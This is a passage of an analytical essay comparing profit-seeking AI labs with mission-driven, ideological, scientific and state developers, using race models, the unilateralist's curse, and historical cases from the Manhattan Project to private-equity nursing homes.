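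The formula leaves out the owners' own risk of dying. Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Meta, argued in a debate about extinction that "if it's dangerous, we won't build it". His argument has some merit. Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 1.3% of the company, so each would bear about $33 million of the $2.5 billion that it loses by buying the safeguard. For a founder with shares worth about $23 billion, that is very cheap for cutting their own chance of dying from 2% to 1%. Someone with $10,000 of shares would lose only about $14.

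So if a disaster would kill everyone, and the owners believed the figures, nearly all of them should want the safeguard. But a disaster, perhaps a huge cyberattack, could do $10 trillion of damage, about a tenth of what the world produces in a year, without killing any of them. Fear of death would then give them no reason to want the safeguard.

Even when everyone's life is at stake, the owners would mainly consider the risk to their own. If the safeguard cost $200 billion, each founder's share of the company's net loss would be about $2.4 billion, a tenth of their fortune, and some might accept the risk instead. Yet the safeguard would save 80 million lives on average, at a cost of $2,500 per life.

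The owners also have to take the danger seriously. Months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He may have been half joking, but he had clearly thought of the danger, and he co-founded the company anyway. An owner who expects a careless rival to build AGI first might also see no point in the safeguard.

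### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI, which works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

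A high *μ* means skill matters more than skipping precautions. If *μ* is 10, a talented team can be perfectly safe and still win, but if *μ* is 0.1, almost any team can win by taking fewer precautions than the others.

Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, or how much it dislikes another team winning. A team doesn't mind who succeeds if its enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1.

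Suppose *n* teams are competing and none knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *ε* × *s* × *e*/*μ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and it is now more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals this loss. This gives *s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*), capped at 1 (total safety), and the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

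Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* set at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
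| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Reducing enmity or making skill more important always makes the race safer. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. If *μ* is 6 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from about 2.1% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

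The surprising result is that development is safest when teams' capabilities are unknown. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, but the smaller its lead, the more it has to cut corners on safety to stay ahead. Public rankings of AI models help customers choose, but they also show every lab how close its rivals are. The "better the devil you know" argument is a reason to prefer developers that outsiders can predict, but the same openness may not be safe between competitors.

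The model's percentages come from a single race with one winner and no regulator, in which a team can make disaster impossible if it is willing to be slow, so they are not forecasts. Askell and colleagues thought that AI companies might instead compete indefinitely, and that a company that enters late can sometimes do better by learning from the leader. They argued that drug companies, which also gain a lot from being first, avoid a race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers already make selling unsafe drugs expensive.

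### Which motives produce enmity?

Personal rivalry raises enmity almost by definition. Zeal can raise it further, since people like those Newport described, who think humanity's fate depends on winning, have a moral reason to hate losing. Armstrong and colleagues left out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, but a fanatic or a government at war could plausibly have that preference.

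So far this supports the case for profit-seekers. But a company that cares only about money can have an enmity of 1 without disliking anyone. If the winner takes the whole market, the losers go bankrupt. A disaster would bankrupt them too, and their shareholders can't lose more than their shares. A rival's success is therefore as bad for the shareholders financially as a disaster, although they would obviously rather lose their money than their lives.

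A profit-seeker's enmity therefore depends on how much money it would make by coming second. If second place is worth 60% of first place, the enmity is 0.4. Several labs are currently worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so second place is clearly valuable now. If AGI let its owner take over everyone else's business, second place might be worth nothing.

Investors who own shares in several labs may lower enmity. An investor with equal stakes in two competing labs doesn't care which one wins. If one stake is worth twice as much as the other, the investor loses half as much when the lab with the smaller stake wins as they would with no stake in it, so their enmity is 0.5. In a two-team race where neither team knows its own or the other's capabilities, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 50% to zero.

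But this works only if these investors can control how fast the labs go. Most shareholders in frontier labs can't, because founders have most of the votes. Google is a more promising case, since it owns part of Anthropic and runs a competing lab. Its Anthropic shares would offset some of its losses if Anthropic won, and it can tell Google DeepMind to slow down. Anthropic has no similar reason to compete less aggressively with Google.

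Askell and colleagues thought that motives other than profit would mostly make companies more responsible and rarely less, so they treated a company that wants only money as "a kind of 'worst case scenario'". They also warned that treating companies as purely greedy can make them so. Their view of other motives is reasonable if the motive is a wish not to hurt people, and their paper discusses employees who object to harmful products. It is much less convincing for rivalry or ideology, which can make losing feel intolerable.

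### Is capitalism to blame?

Lovely's article, a cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin, blames the economic system. It argues that profit-maximising companies will keep "externalizing risks the rest of us never agreed to bear". Google, alarmed by competition from OpenAI, declared a "code red" and rushed out its own chatbot, Bard, although employees objected and internally called it "a pathological liar". Companies invested more than $600 billion in AI between 2020 and 2022, while a September 2022 estimate put the number of full-time AI safety researchers at 400.

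Lovely has since written *Obsolete*, a book about the industry's attempt to replace human workers. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) describes how the book treats this attempt as a problem of political economy, and concludes that the way out requires limiting the power of technology companies.

If Lovely is right, the profit motive is a large part of the danger, and looking for a safer kind of profit-seeker is a poor plan. But Lovely also quotes Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety and a safety adviser to xAI at the time, who doubted that intentions "particularly matter" when competition is so intense.

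The race model suggests when this is true. If skill hardly matters, with *μ* at 0.1, five teams that know nobody's capabilities have a 98% chance of disaster at an enmity of 1 and a 96% chance at 0.5. Better intentions barely reduce the risk unless they remove enmity entirely. But with two teams and *μ* at 1, the same change in enmity lowers the risk from 50% to zero.

The usual reply to Lovely is that other systems would race too. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, yet it built nuclear and biological weapons, and in 1980 it spent a larger share of its economy on research and development than the United States, Japan or Germany did. It was not careful either. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people, and the authorities blamed the deaths on bad meat. China's government has its own reasons for wanting a lead in AI, and it directs and funds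 much of the country's AI industry.

A defender of Lovely's view can answer that governments have more to weigh than companies do. AGI might make a country richer and stronger, but it could also put millions out of work, and a government has to worry about unrest in a way that a company doesn't. A company can also leave the public to bear the risk of a disaster, while a government is responsible for that public, at least in theory. And officials wouldn't personally get rich from spending a fifth of the national income on computers, so they might never do it.

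This last point is persuasive about speed. Private investors are probably building AGI faster than planners would have, and a slower pace would leave more time for safety research. But the point is a much weaker argument that a state would be more careful once it had decided to race, and the Soviet record suggests it would not be.

Suppose governments took over the labs, and five companies with an enmity of 0.5 became two hostile states with an enmity of 1. With *μ* at 1, the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 50% if nobody knew any capabilities, and would stay at about 67% if everyone knew all of them. Having fewer competitors would roughly make up for their greater hostility. With no capabilities known, the five companies would be safer than the two states if the companies' enmity were below 0.4.

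## Developers moved by mission, ideology, ambition or state power

The race model describes a developer's motive with a single number for how much it minds a rival's success. Motives also affect what a developer builds, whose objections it takes seriously and what could make it stop. The fourth premise of the "better the devil you know" argument is that the realistic alternatives to profit-seekers are less well known and that some are far worse. But charities, zealots, scientists and governments have all run dangerous projects, so people know more about them than the proverb implies.

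### Mission and the ban on paying out profits

The best-known reason to trust a nonprofit comes from the legal scholar Henry Hansmann. Hwang and Lund's *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* calls his 1980 account the leading economic theory of why nonprofit businesses exist. Hansmann started from purchases that the buyer can't check, a problem he called contract failure. Someone who pays a relief organisation to feed a hungry family abroad will never meet the family. A company could send half the food and keep the difference for its owners. A nonprofit's managers could cheat too, but they have less to gain because the law forbids them to pay out the proceeds as profit.

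This theory seems to fit AGI well, because hardly anyone outside a lab can tell whether the lab tested a model properly. OpenAI appealed to this kind of trust in its nonprofit period. But Hansmann was writing about people who pay and can choose a nonprofit over a for-profit company, whereas bystanders whom a dangerous model might harm can't choose who develops it.

*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) argues that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, even towards their customers. Nonprofit managers also have a reason to cheat, because they want leisure as well as income, and poor work takes less effort. At an AI lab, that might mean skipping a tedious round of safety tests. This is a fair warning about managers who care only about income and leisure, but it doesn't cover people who took the job because they believe in the mission.

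In *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), Cathy Hwang and Dorothy Lund think a purpose can motivate employees and also replace monitoring by shareholders, because staff and others can hold the organisation to it. The purpose has to be clear and specific for this to work. They doubt that contract failure, where customers can't judge the quality of what they buy, explains much today. Rankings tell students a lot about universities, and most dentists work for profit although few patients can judge a filling.

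Knowing that a lab aims to benefit humanity isn't enough to predict whether it will charge more or less than a profit-maximising company. *Price of Intelligence* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2025) works out how a firm with a social mandate should price AI. If the firm cares about total welfare, it should charge close to what the AI costs to run. If it mainly wants to protect workers from sudden disruption, it should at first charge more than a profit-maximiser would.

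A charity has no shareholders to restrain it, so much depends on public officials. In *An Open Letter*, Not For Private Gain reminded the attorneys general who oversee OpenAI that they could protect its charitable purpose on the public's behalf, and they eventually preserved the nonprofit's control. Otherwise, a nonprofit is well protected from outsiders. Hwang and Lund give the example of the chocolate maker Hershey, whose nonprofit owner turned down an offer from the food company Mondelez in 2024. The same protection would help a careful lab resist greedy investors, but it would also help a careless lab ignore worried ones.

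The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence* contends that corporate governance has failed to prevent "amoral drift" at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the surrounding technology industry may threaten their missions more than traditional shareholders do. Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023 fits this account, since most of the pressure to reinstate him came from Microsoft and OpenAI's own staff. But if mission-driven labs usually fail by becoming ordinary companies, people who prefer ordinary companies have little reason to consider that outcome far worse.

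### Why the good actor wants to be first

A mission can also go wrong while everyone involved still believes in it, because developers will race for the sake of safety if they fear that authoritarian countries could otherwise win. *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* (Pillay, 2025) quotes Amodei as saying that almost every decision he makes is "balanced on the edge of a knife". He worries that building too fast could mean losing control of AI, but also that "if we don't build fast enough, then the authoritarian countries could win".

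Competing with a less careful lab can be the right decision. Suppose a careful lab thinks its own AGI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's would have a 20% chance. If the careful lab stays out, the risk is 20%. If it competes, both labs have to hurry, which adds five percentage points to each figure. The risk is then 15% if the careful lab wins and 25% if it loses, so competing makes the world safer only if the careful lab has a better than even chance of winning.

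Several competitors can believe they have a better than even chance of building AGI first, though at most one of them can be right, and each may think it is the careful one. OpenAI's founders wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI, partly because they disagreed with its approach to safety. Both groups' good intentions helped increase the number of leading labs from one to three, though other companies would probably have joined the race once they saw how much money they could make.

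Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, told Pillay that AI teams have had to skip steps "in order to beat a competitor to launch day". A lab that skips steps because it fears a worse developer will win may stop only if it has evidence that its rivals are slowing down too.

### The unilateralist's curse

Well-meaning developers can also cause harm simply because there are several of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider *N* groups, any of which can take some step alone, such as releasing a powerful model. Each wants to do so only if it would benefit everyone. Suppose it would in fact do harm, and each group independently has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking otherwise. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

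1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If five groups each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly releasing the model, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one releases it. With ten groups, that chance rises to 65%. No group in this example is selfish or biased towards release. But the most optimistic group decides for everyone, and it is the one most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

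Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, thought this secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear weapons, so they pieced together the mechanism and published it. They knew this might help other countries build the bomb, but judged the benefits to be greater. Bostrom and his co-authors think it may be too soon to say whether the staff were wrong.

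A group can partly protect itself by asking what it would mean if nobody else thought release was wise. In one version of the model, a group that is the only one able to act should go ahead whenever it estimates that the benefits outweigh the harm. But if four groups could act, each should wait until its estimate of the net benefit is at least as large as its typical error. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* stresses that rational agents need not suffer from the curse. This is true, but people who start an AGI lab presumably trust their own judgement more than most.

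*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes the opposite side, and plenty of progress has come from people who ignored a consensus. That record is reassuring about inventions that people could abandon if they turned out badly, but less so about a model that might do irreversible damage.

The curse also applies to agreements that need everyone's consent, as when one permanent member of the UN Security Council vetoes a resolution. If five well-meaning labs each had a 10% chance of rejecting a beneficial pause, there would be a 41% chance that at least one blocked it.

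None of this shows that profit-seekers would do better. A company might release a model that it correctly judged to be harmful, because others would suffer the harm. If five companies each had a 50% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one release would be 97%. If a large penalty cut each company's chance to 1%, the chance of at least one release would fall to about 5%, far below the idealists' 41%. The same penalty might have little effect on a group that thought it was saving lives.

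### Could a well-meaning developer hold back the others?

Even a mission-driven developer that made no mistakes might achieve very little. In *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* (2025), the economist Joshua Gans models a developer that wants to minimise harm from "unrestricted" AGI products. He deliberately makes its task easy by assuming that the dangers are real, safe AGI is possible, and some funders will accept less than the maximum profit. He explains in *Would OpenAI's High-Minded Goals have ever worked?* that he also assumes the safe version is cheap to make. But the developer has to cover its costs, and for-profit rivals can build AGI too if they spend enough.

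Some customers will pay more for an unrestricted product. Suppose 50 customers would pay $60 for either version of AGI, and another 50 would pay $60 for the safe version or $100 for the unrestricted one. A socially minded developer that sells only safe AGI earns at most $6,000. A for-profit company with no competitors can earn $8,000 by charging the second group $100 for the unrestricted version. If AGI costs $7,000 to develop, only the for-profit company can afford it. In Gans's model, the company therefore has more reason to race and more money to spend on racing.

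If the socially minded developer somehow built AGI first, it might deter rivals, but only if they could not recover their costs while competing with it. Gans thinks they usually could. Competition would then lower the price of unrestricted AGI and more people would use it, so the developer might prefer not to have tried.

The 2023 version, *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, concluded that such a developer would have "neither the incentive nor ability" to limit unrestricted AGI once it had competitors. The published paper says instead that the developer could limit it only at "a prohibitive financial cost". This is less absolute, since a very rich donor might be willing to pay.

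The main limitation of Gans's model is that it leaves out the law. In the example, the company's advantage comes entirely from charging half its customers an extra $40. A tax or liability of $40 for each unrestricted sale would remove that advantage. The model is also about harm from products that people buy, so it has little bearing on accidents during training. If Gans is right, mission-driven developers are no more dangerous than profit-seekers, but the public shouldn't rely on them to hold profit-seekers back. He concluded that lasting safety would require a global effort run by governments.

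### Accelerationists and successionists

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement to develop AI as fast as possible. The physicist Guillaume Verdon set out its principles in 2022 under the name Beff Jezos. His *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* start from the theory that life arose because matter tends to arrange itself in ways that extract energy from its surroundings. On this view, intelligence and markets continue that process, so speeding them up furthers a natural physical tendency. But a process isn't worth speeding up just because matter tends toward it, since harmful processes such as forest fires also release a great deal of energy.

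The movement's founders described their aims more plainly in an online discussion transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). They wanted to "advance civilization" by contributing to the "techno-capital machine", and objected to giving control to "a few hall monitors". An accelerationist developer would therefore probably release its models quickly and oppose regulation, as many companies already do. Verdon himself founded a computer chip company.

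Critics sometimes accuse accelerationists of not minding if AI kills everyone. A commenter on *based beff jezos and the accelerationists* calls this a smear, because Verdon thinks a world with less consciousness would be worse. In the commenter's view, the real disagreement is over whether markets will make AI behave well on their own. If the commenter is right, accelerationists rely on customers and competitors to restrain them, and those pressures do least to protect people outside the transaction. A fine would still hurt an accelerationist's company, but its founder would probably fight the law on principle, even when complying was cheaper.

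Successionists go further and welcome the prospect of AI eventually taking over from humanity. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton said in Shanghai in 2025 that the world has no consensus, that people will eventually create true intelligence, that it will surpass human intelligence, and that power naturally flows to the most intelligent. Sutton's abstract for his talk *The future of AI* concludes that people should embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". According to Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he also thinks it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves.

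All four of Sutton's claims could be true without giving anyone a reason to welcome the result. Death is inevitable, for example, but people still go to the doctor to delay it. A lack of consensus today also doesn't prove that people could never agree to limit AI. *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* makes a different objection, that people may defend their own place in the world without first proving that it is the best arrangement.

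A developer who held this view might not count losing control of AI as a failure. Self-interest gives most developers some reason to prevent it, so successionism removes one of the few safeguards that work without a regulator. Sutton favours "decentralized cooperation" over central control and does not run a frontier lab. A successionist who ran one would still need billions of dollars from investors, most of whom presumably want humanity to survive. Thompson's claim that investors hold messianic leaders in check is strongest here, provided the investors know what the leader believes and have enough votes to act on it.

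### Aum Shinrikyo

Fines could not have deterred Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement whose leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war and taught that killing people could save their souls. It ran computer shops and restaurants, and by the mid-1990s it had about 10,000 members in Japan and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It spent around $30 million on a plant meant to make 70 tonnes of the nerve gas sarin.

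In June 1994, members of Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were about to rule on a land dispute involving the group, and killed eight people. On 20 March 1995, five members punctured bags of sarin on Tokyo subway trains, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. Shoko Asahara, the group's leader, expected a police raid and hoped the attack would disrupt it.

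A penalty deters people who would rather keep their money or their freedom than do the harm. Aum wanted money too, but only as a means, and the threat of legal action seems to have made it more violent. Its attacks could have done far more damage, but its sarin was impure, and the anthrax it sprayed in Tokyo in 1993 was a strain so weak that vets used it as a vaccine. The police could also have stopped Aum by force. They had found traces of sarin near its compound months before the subway attack, but were wary of acting against a legally recognised religion.

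So Aum supports the claim that some alternatives to profit-seekers are far worse, but it doesn't show that such groups are realistic developers of AGI. Hundreds of millions of dollars paid for a chemical plant, but would cover only a tiny part of the computing a frontier lab buys. A similar group today would be much more likely to download or steal a powerful model. Preventing that depends on how well developers guard their models, and a company can be careless about this too.

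### Scientific ambition

A scientist who wants to be first with a discovery has reason to work quickly and publish, and little reason to spend a year on precautions that won't earn citations. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, told a government hearing in 1954 that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded.

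*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) offers some evidence about whether scientists took more care over AGI than companies did. Among the 45 projects it found, corporate projects were more likely than academic ones to work on safety. The corporate projects tended to state that they wanted to benefit humanity, while the academic ones tended to state that they wanted to advance knowledge.

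In *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) found 72 projects, partly because they searched more widely. The table counts a project as engaged if it worked on AGI safety or at least acknowledged the problem.

| Projects in 2020 | Engaged with safety |
|---|---|
| Based only at companies | 19 of 42 (45%) |
| Based only at academic institutions | 5 of 13 (38%) |
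| Based only at nonprofits | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Only humanitarian goals | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Only intellectual goals | 4 of 11 (36%) |

The gap between companies and universities is so small that if one more academic project had mentioned safety, the academics would have been slightly ahead, at 46%. The gap between projects with humanitarian goals and those with intellectual goals is larger, but it also depends on few projects. Fitzgerald and her colleagues identified a cluster of companies that took safety seriously and said they wanted to benefit humanity, but many small companies showed no sign of interest in safety. So the surveys give some reason to worry about curiosity as a motive, but no reason to think the profit motive led some companies to take safety seriously.

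The surveys' method could also have produced some of these differences. The researchers relied on public statements, so a project that took precautions without announcing them looks the same as one that took none. They searched mainly in English and could determine a position on safety for only 34 of the 72 projects. They recorded a profit motive only when a project stated it. Just three did, although 45 were at for-profit companies. They also left out deep learning projects that did not explicitly aim at AGI, and today's frontier models are built with deep learning.

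The field has changed greatly since the surveys. The largest projects in 2020 included DeepMind, OpenAI and two academic attempts to simulate the brain, and Anthropic did not exist yet. Universities can no longer afford to compete at the frontier, so scientists who want to build AGI mostly have to work for companies. They bring their ambition with them, so choosing a profit-seeking developer doesn't remove the scientific motive.

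### The Manhattan Project after Germany's defeat

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. Bostrom and his co-authors recount that he first vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which helped start Britain's project. He later joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build the atomic bomb.

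By late 1944 the evidence suggested that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb, and Rotblat left the Manhattan Project. Very few of his colleagues did the same. He recalled in 1985 that the reason they gave most often for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the project tested its first bomb in July, and in August the United States dropped two on Japan, killing more than 100,000 people.

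Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb. The government had a broader aim, and it was still at war with Japan after Germany surrendered. In July 1945, 70 scientists signed a petition asking President Harry Truman not to use the bomb before offering Japan clear terms of surrender, but it did not reach him in time. An observer would have predicted the government's conduct much better by assuming that it wanted a decisive weapon, whoever the enemy was, than by taking the fear of Germany as the project's purpose and expecting the work to stop or slow down.

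So governments can be fairly predictable if outsiders disregard their stated reasons. The more worrying lesson is that idealists who work with a government can lose control of what they build. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told Pillay that some AI executives are facing an "Oppenheimer moment", in which the builders of a technology realise that they are losing control of it. A mission-driven lab that builds AGI first could lose control of it a week later if its government decided that the model was a weapon.

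### Biopreparat

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing or stockpiling such weapons. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian drug organisation, to develop new biological weapons in secret. Biopreparat eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

The convention had no inspections. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Biopreparat had no customers to lose, and no Soviet citizen could sue it. President Richard Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but some of Biopreparat's leaders apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating as well.

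The fourth premise is well supported for developers like this. Outsiders knew that the Soviet government wanted military power, but they couldn't see how it was pursuing it. An AGI project inside an authoritarian state could be just as hard to see, whereas a company's investors, customers and former employees make secrecy harder. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no sign in 2020 that any government was pursuing AGI as a major strategic goal, but acknowledged that a secret programme would not have appeared in their data.

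### Do democracies weigh public harm better than companies?

Nixon's decision shows that a democracy can give up a terrible weapon without waiting for its rivals to do the same, though his motives were partly self-interested. The United States already had nuclear weapons, and its officials did not want poorer countries to copy a cheaper way of killing millions of people.

Democracies also have a more general reason to be careful, since their voters would be among the victims of a disaster. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's owners would have refused a $20 billion safeguard that made a $10 trillion disaster one percentage point less likely. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it bore a quarter of the damage, the safeguard would be worth $25 billion to Americans, so a government that cared only about them should still buy it. A country that bore 3% of the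 damage would value it at only $3 billion. Even a perfectly democratic government can therefore ignore most of the harm if most of the victims live abroad.

Voters also can't weigh risks that nobody tells them about. Truman learned of the Manhattan Project only when he became president in April 1945, after almost three months as vice president. Between 1951 and 1962, the government exploded about 100 nuclear devices above ground in Nevada while assuring people downwind that they were safe. Some of those people later developed cancer and sued. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the government was immune because the decisions about testing and warnings were matters of policy. The government could therefore refuse to compensate them even though it had the money, which a company might not.

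Congress set up a compensation fund in 1990, decades after the tests. Public alarm about fallout had already helped persuade the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, a ban that no single company could have arranged. France and China did not sign, and France kept testing above ground until 1974 and China until 1980.

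## Evidence from nursing homes, nuclear power, public utilities and spaceflight

Nobody has built AGI, so nobody can compare a company's AGI with a government's. But companies and public bodies have both run power plants, hospitals and water systems for decades, and investors have bought nursing homes and nuclear reactors that kept operating under new management. These cases allow fairer comparisons than the history of a single weapons programme, although most of the accidents in them are small.

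### When ownership should matter

In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) asked when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a company to do so. Their theory is about what contracts leave out. If a contract could specify everything, the government could demand the same service from either provider, so ownership would make no difference.

Someone who runs a prison can put effort into cutting costs or into improving the service. The contract may specify the number of meals and hours of training but not the quality of the guards. A private owner can hire worse guards without asking anyone and keep all the savings, while prisoners and the public suffer the damage. The owner has to negotiate with the government to earn anything from an improvement, and in the model gets half its value.

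A public manager needs the government's permission for both kinds of change. The government weighs the damage from a cut against the savings, so the manager gains little from a harmful one. But the manager also gains less from an improvement than a private owner would, because the government can replace the manager and still use part of the idea.

Suppose a manager has two ideas, each of which would take $40,000 worth of effort to develop. One is to hire cheaper staff, which would save $100,000 but do $80,000 of damage to quality. The other is to improve care, which would be worth $100,000. If the manager works for the government, the government could get half the benefit of either idea without the manager.

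| Idea | Gain to society | Gain to a private owner | Gain to a public manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper staff | −$20,000 | $60,000 | −$35,000 |
| Better care | $60,000 | $10,000 | −$15,000 |

A private owner would pursue both ideas, including the harmful one, and a public manager would pursue neither. Society is $40,000 better off with the private owner. But if the public manager were impossible to replace, better care would be worth $10,000 to the manager too. The manager would then pursue only that idea, and society would be $60,000 better off.

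So companies do better than public bodies when cutting costs does little damage, as in rubbish collection. Public bodies do better when cutting costs does a lot of damage and either there is little to improve or public managers are about as motivated as private ones. Hart and colleagues thought this probably described prisons. Over 15 months, a private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while two state prisons reported 21 and 51, though the three may have recorded injuries differently.

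Competition can remove the problem if customers can judge quality and switch providers, since a company then loses money when its service gets worse. The theory also applies to regulation, which, like a contract, can leave gaps. A law can require an AI lab to publish a safety plan, but it can't easily specify how hard the lab's staff should look for bad news.

The basic model assumes that officials want what is best for the public, but a corrupt politician might sell a prison too cheaply for a bribe, and one who wants votes might keep it public to give supporters jobs. Economists also disagree about why public managers have weak incentives. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* attributes the weak incentives to managers' lack of control and softer limits on their budgets, instead of assuming that public managers are easier to replace.

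### Nursing homes bought by private equity

Private equity firms buy companies largely with borrowed money and usually aim to sell them within three to seven years. The fund's managers typically keep 20% of the profits, so they have a strong reason to raise a company's value quickly. In American nursing homes, they can do this with little need to please customers, because the government provides about 75% of the average home's revenue and doesn't pay more for better care, and patients tend to choose a nearby home.

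*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied 4.2 million nursing home patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Private equity firms had bought 1,674 of the homes in 128 deals. The study compared changes in death rates at these homes with those at other for-profit homes over the same years. After a purchase, the share of patients who died during their stay or within 90 days of leaving rose by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2%.

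That comparison probably understates the harm, because the homes started admitting healthier patients after the purchase. So Gupta and colleagues also used the distance from each patient's address to the nearest home of each kind. Living near a private equity home makes patients more likely to go there but has almost nothing to do with how ill they are. With this method, going to a private equity home raised the death rate by about two percentage points, or 11%. The researchers estimate this amounted to about 22,500 additional deaths over 12 years.

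The new owners cut the hours of nursing assistants, who help patients move, wash and use the toilet, by about 3% per patient. They employed more registered nurses, who provide the most medical care, and deaths rose proportionally less among the sickest patients than among the others. This fits the theory well, since it is hard to specify in a contract how quickly someone should come when a patient calls. Interest payments more than tripled, and the amount billed per stay rose by 8%.

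The study's main weakness is that private equity firms chose which homes to buy. The researchers allowed for lasting differences between homes and found no sign that deaths were already rising before the purchases, but the effect might differ at homes the firms didn't want. Other studies are less negative. Gupta and colleagues cite one that found little decline in quality at five chains in Ohio, and another in which private equity increased nurse staffing where homes faced more competition and reduced it where they faced less.

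The study shows that profit-seeking owners can become more dangerous when they have more debt, less time and larger rewards for success. It can't show that they are more dangerous than charities, because every home in the main comparison was already run for profit.

### Nuclear reactors sold to power producers

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities sold about half the country's nuclear reactors to independent power companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices based on their costs, so they had less reason to worry about idle reactors. The new owners sold electricity at market prices. At $40 per megawatt-hour, an owner loses nearly $1 million in sales for each day a 1,000-megawatt reactor is shut down.

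Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared reactors that were sold with those that weren't, before and after the sales, and found that safety improved. Sold reactors had fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes caused by malfunctions and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also produced considerably more electricity. In a summary of the research, Hausman (2014) suggests that the new owners maintained their plants better because safety problems lead to long and expensive shutdowns.

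The improvement may not be real. Such events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), Lei and Tsai re-examined the data on malfunctions and corrected what they considered errors. They found a much smaller effect, which became statistically insignificant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded to their criticisms in *Comment* (2019). The more cautious conclusion is that there is no good evidence that the sales made reactors less safe, though critics of profit had expected them to.

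Hausman warns that this result depends on a strict regulator that can close unsafe plants, and that it might not hold for a plant about to shut for good. Other research supports the first warning. According to *Uranium Triangle* (2022), American reactors that had longer reviews before getting an operating licence later had fewer reportable safety events. This is only a correlation, but it held after controlling for many other differences between reactors. Regulators can also become less effective without any change in the law. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, trace some weak nuclear oversight to relationships and routines inside the agencies.

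Most of the utilities that sold reactors also had shareholders, so this too compares profit-seekers with different incentives. Stronger profit incentives seem to have caused deaths among nursing home patients but no visible harm at reactors. Predicting both results would have required knowing that bad management stops a reactor, but not a nursing home, from earning money, as well as knowing that the new owners wanted more profit.

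### Public and private polluters

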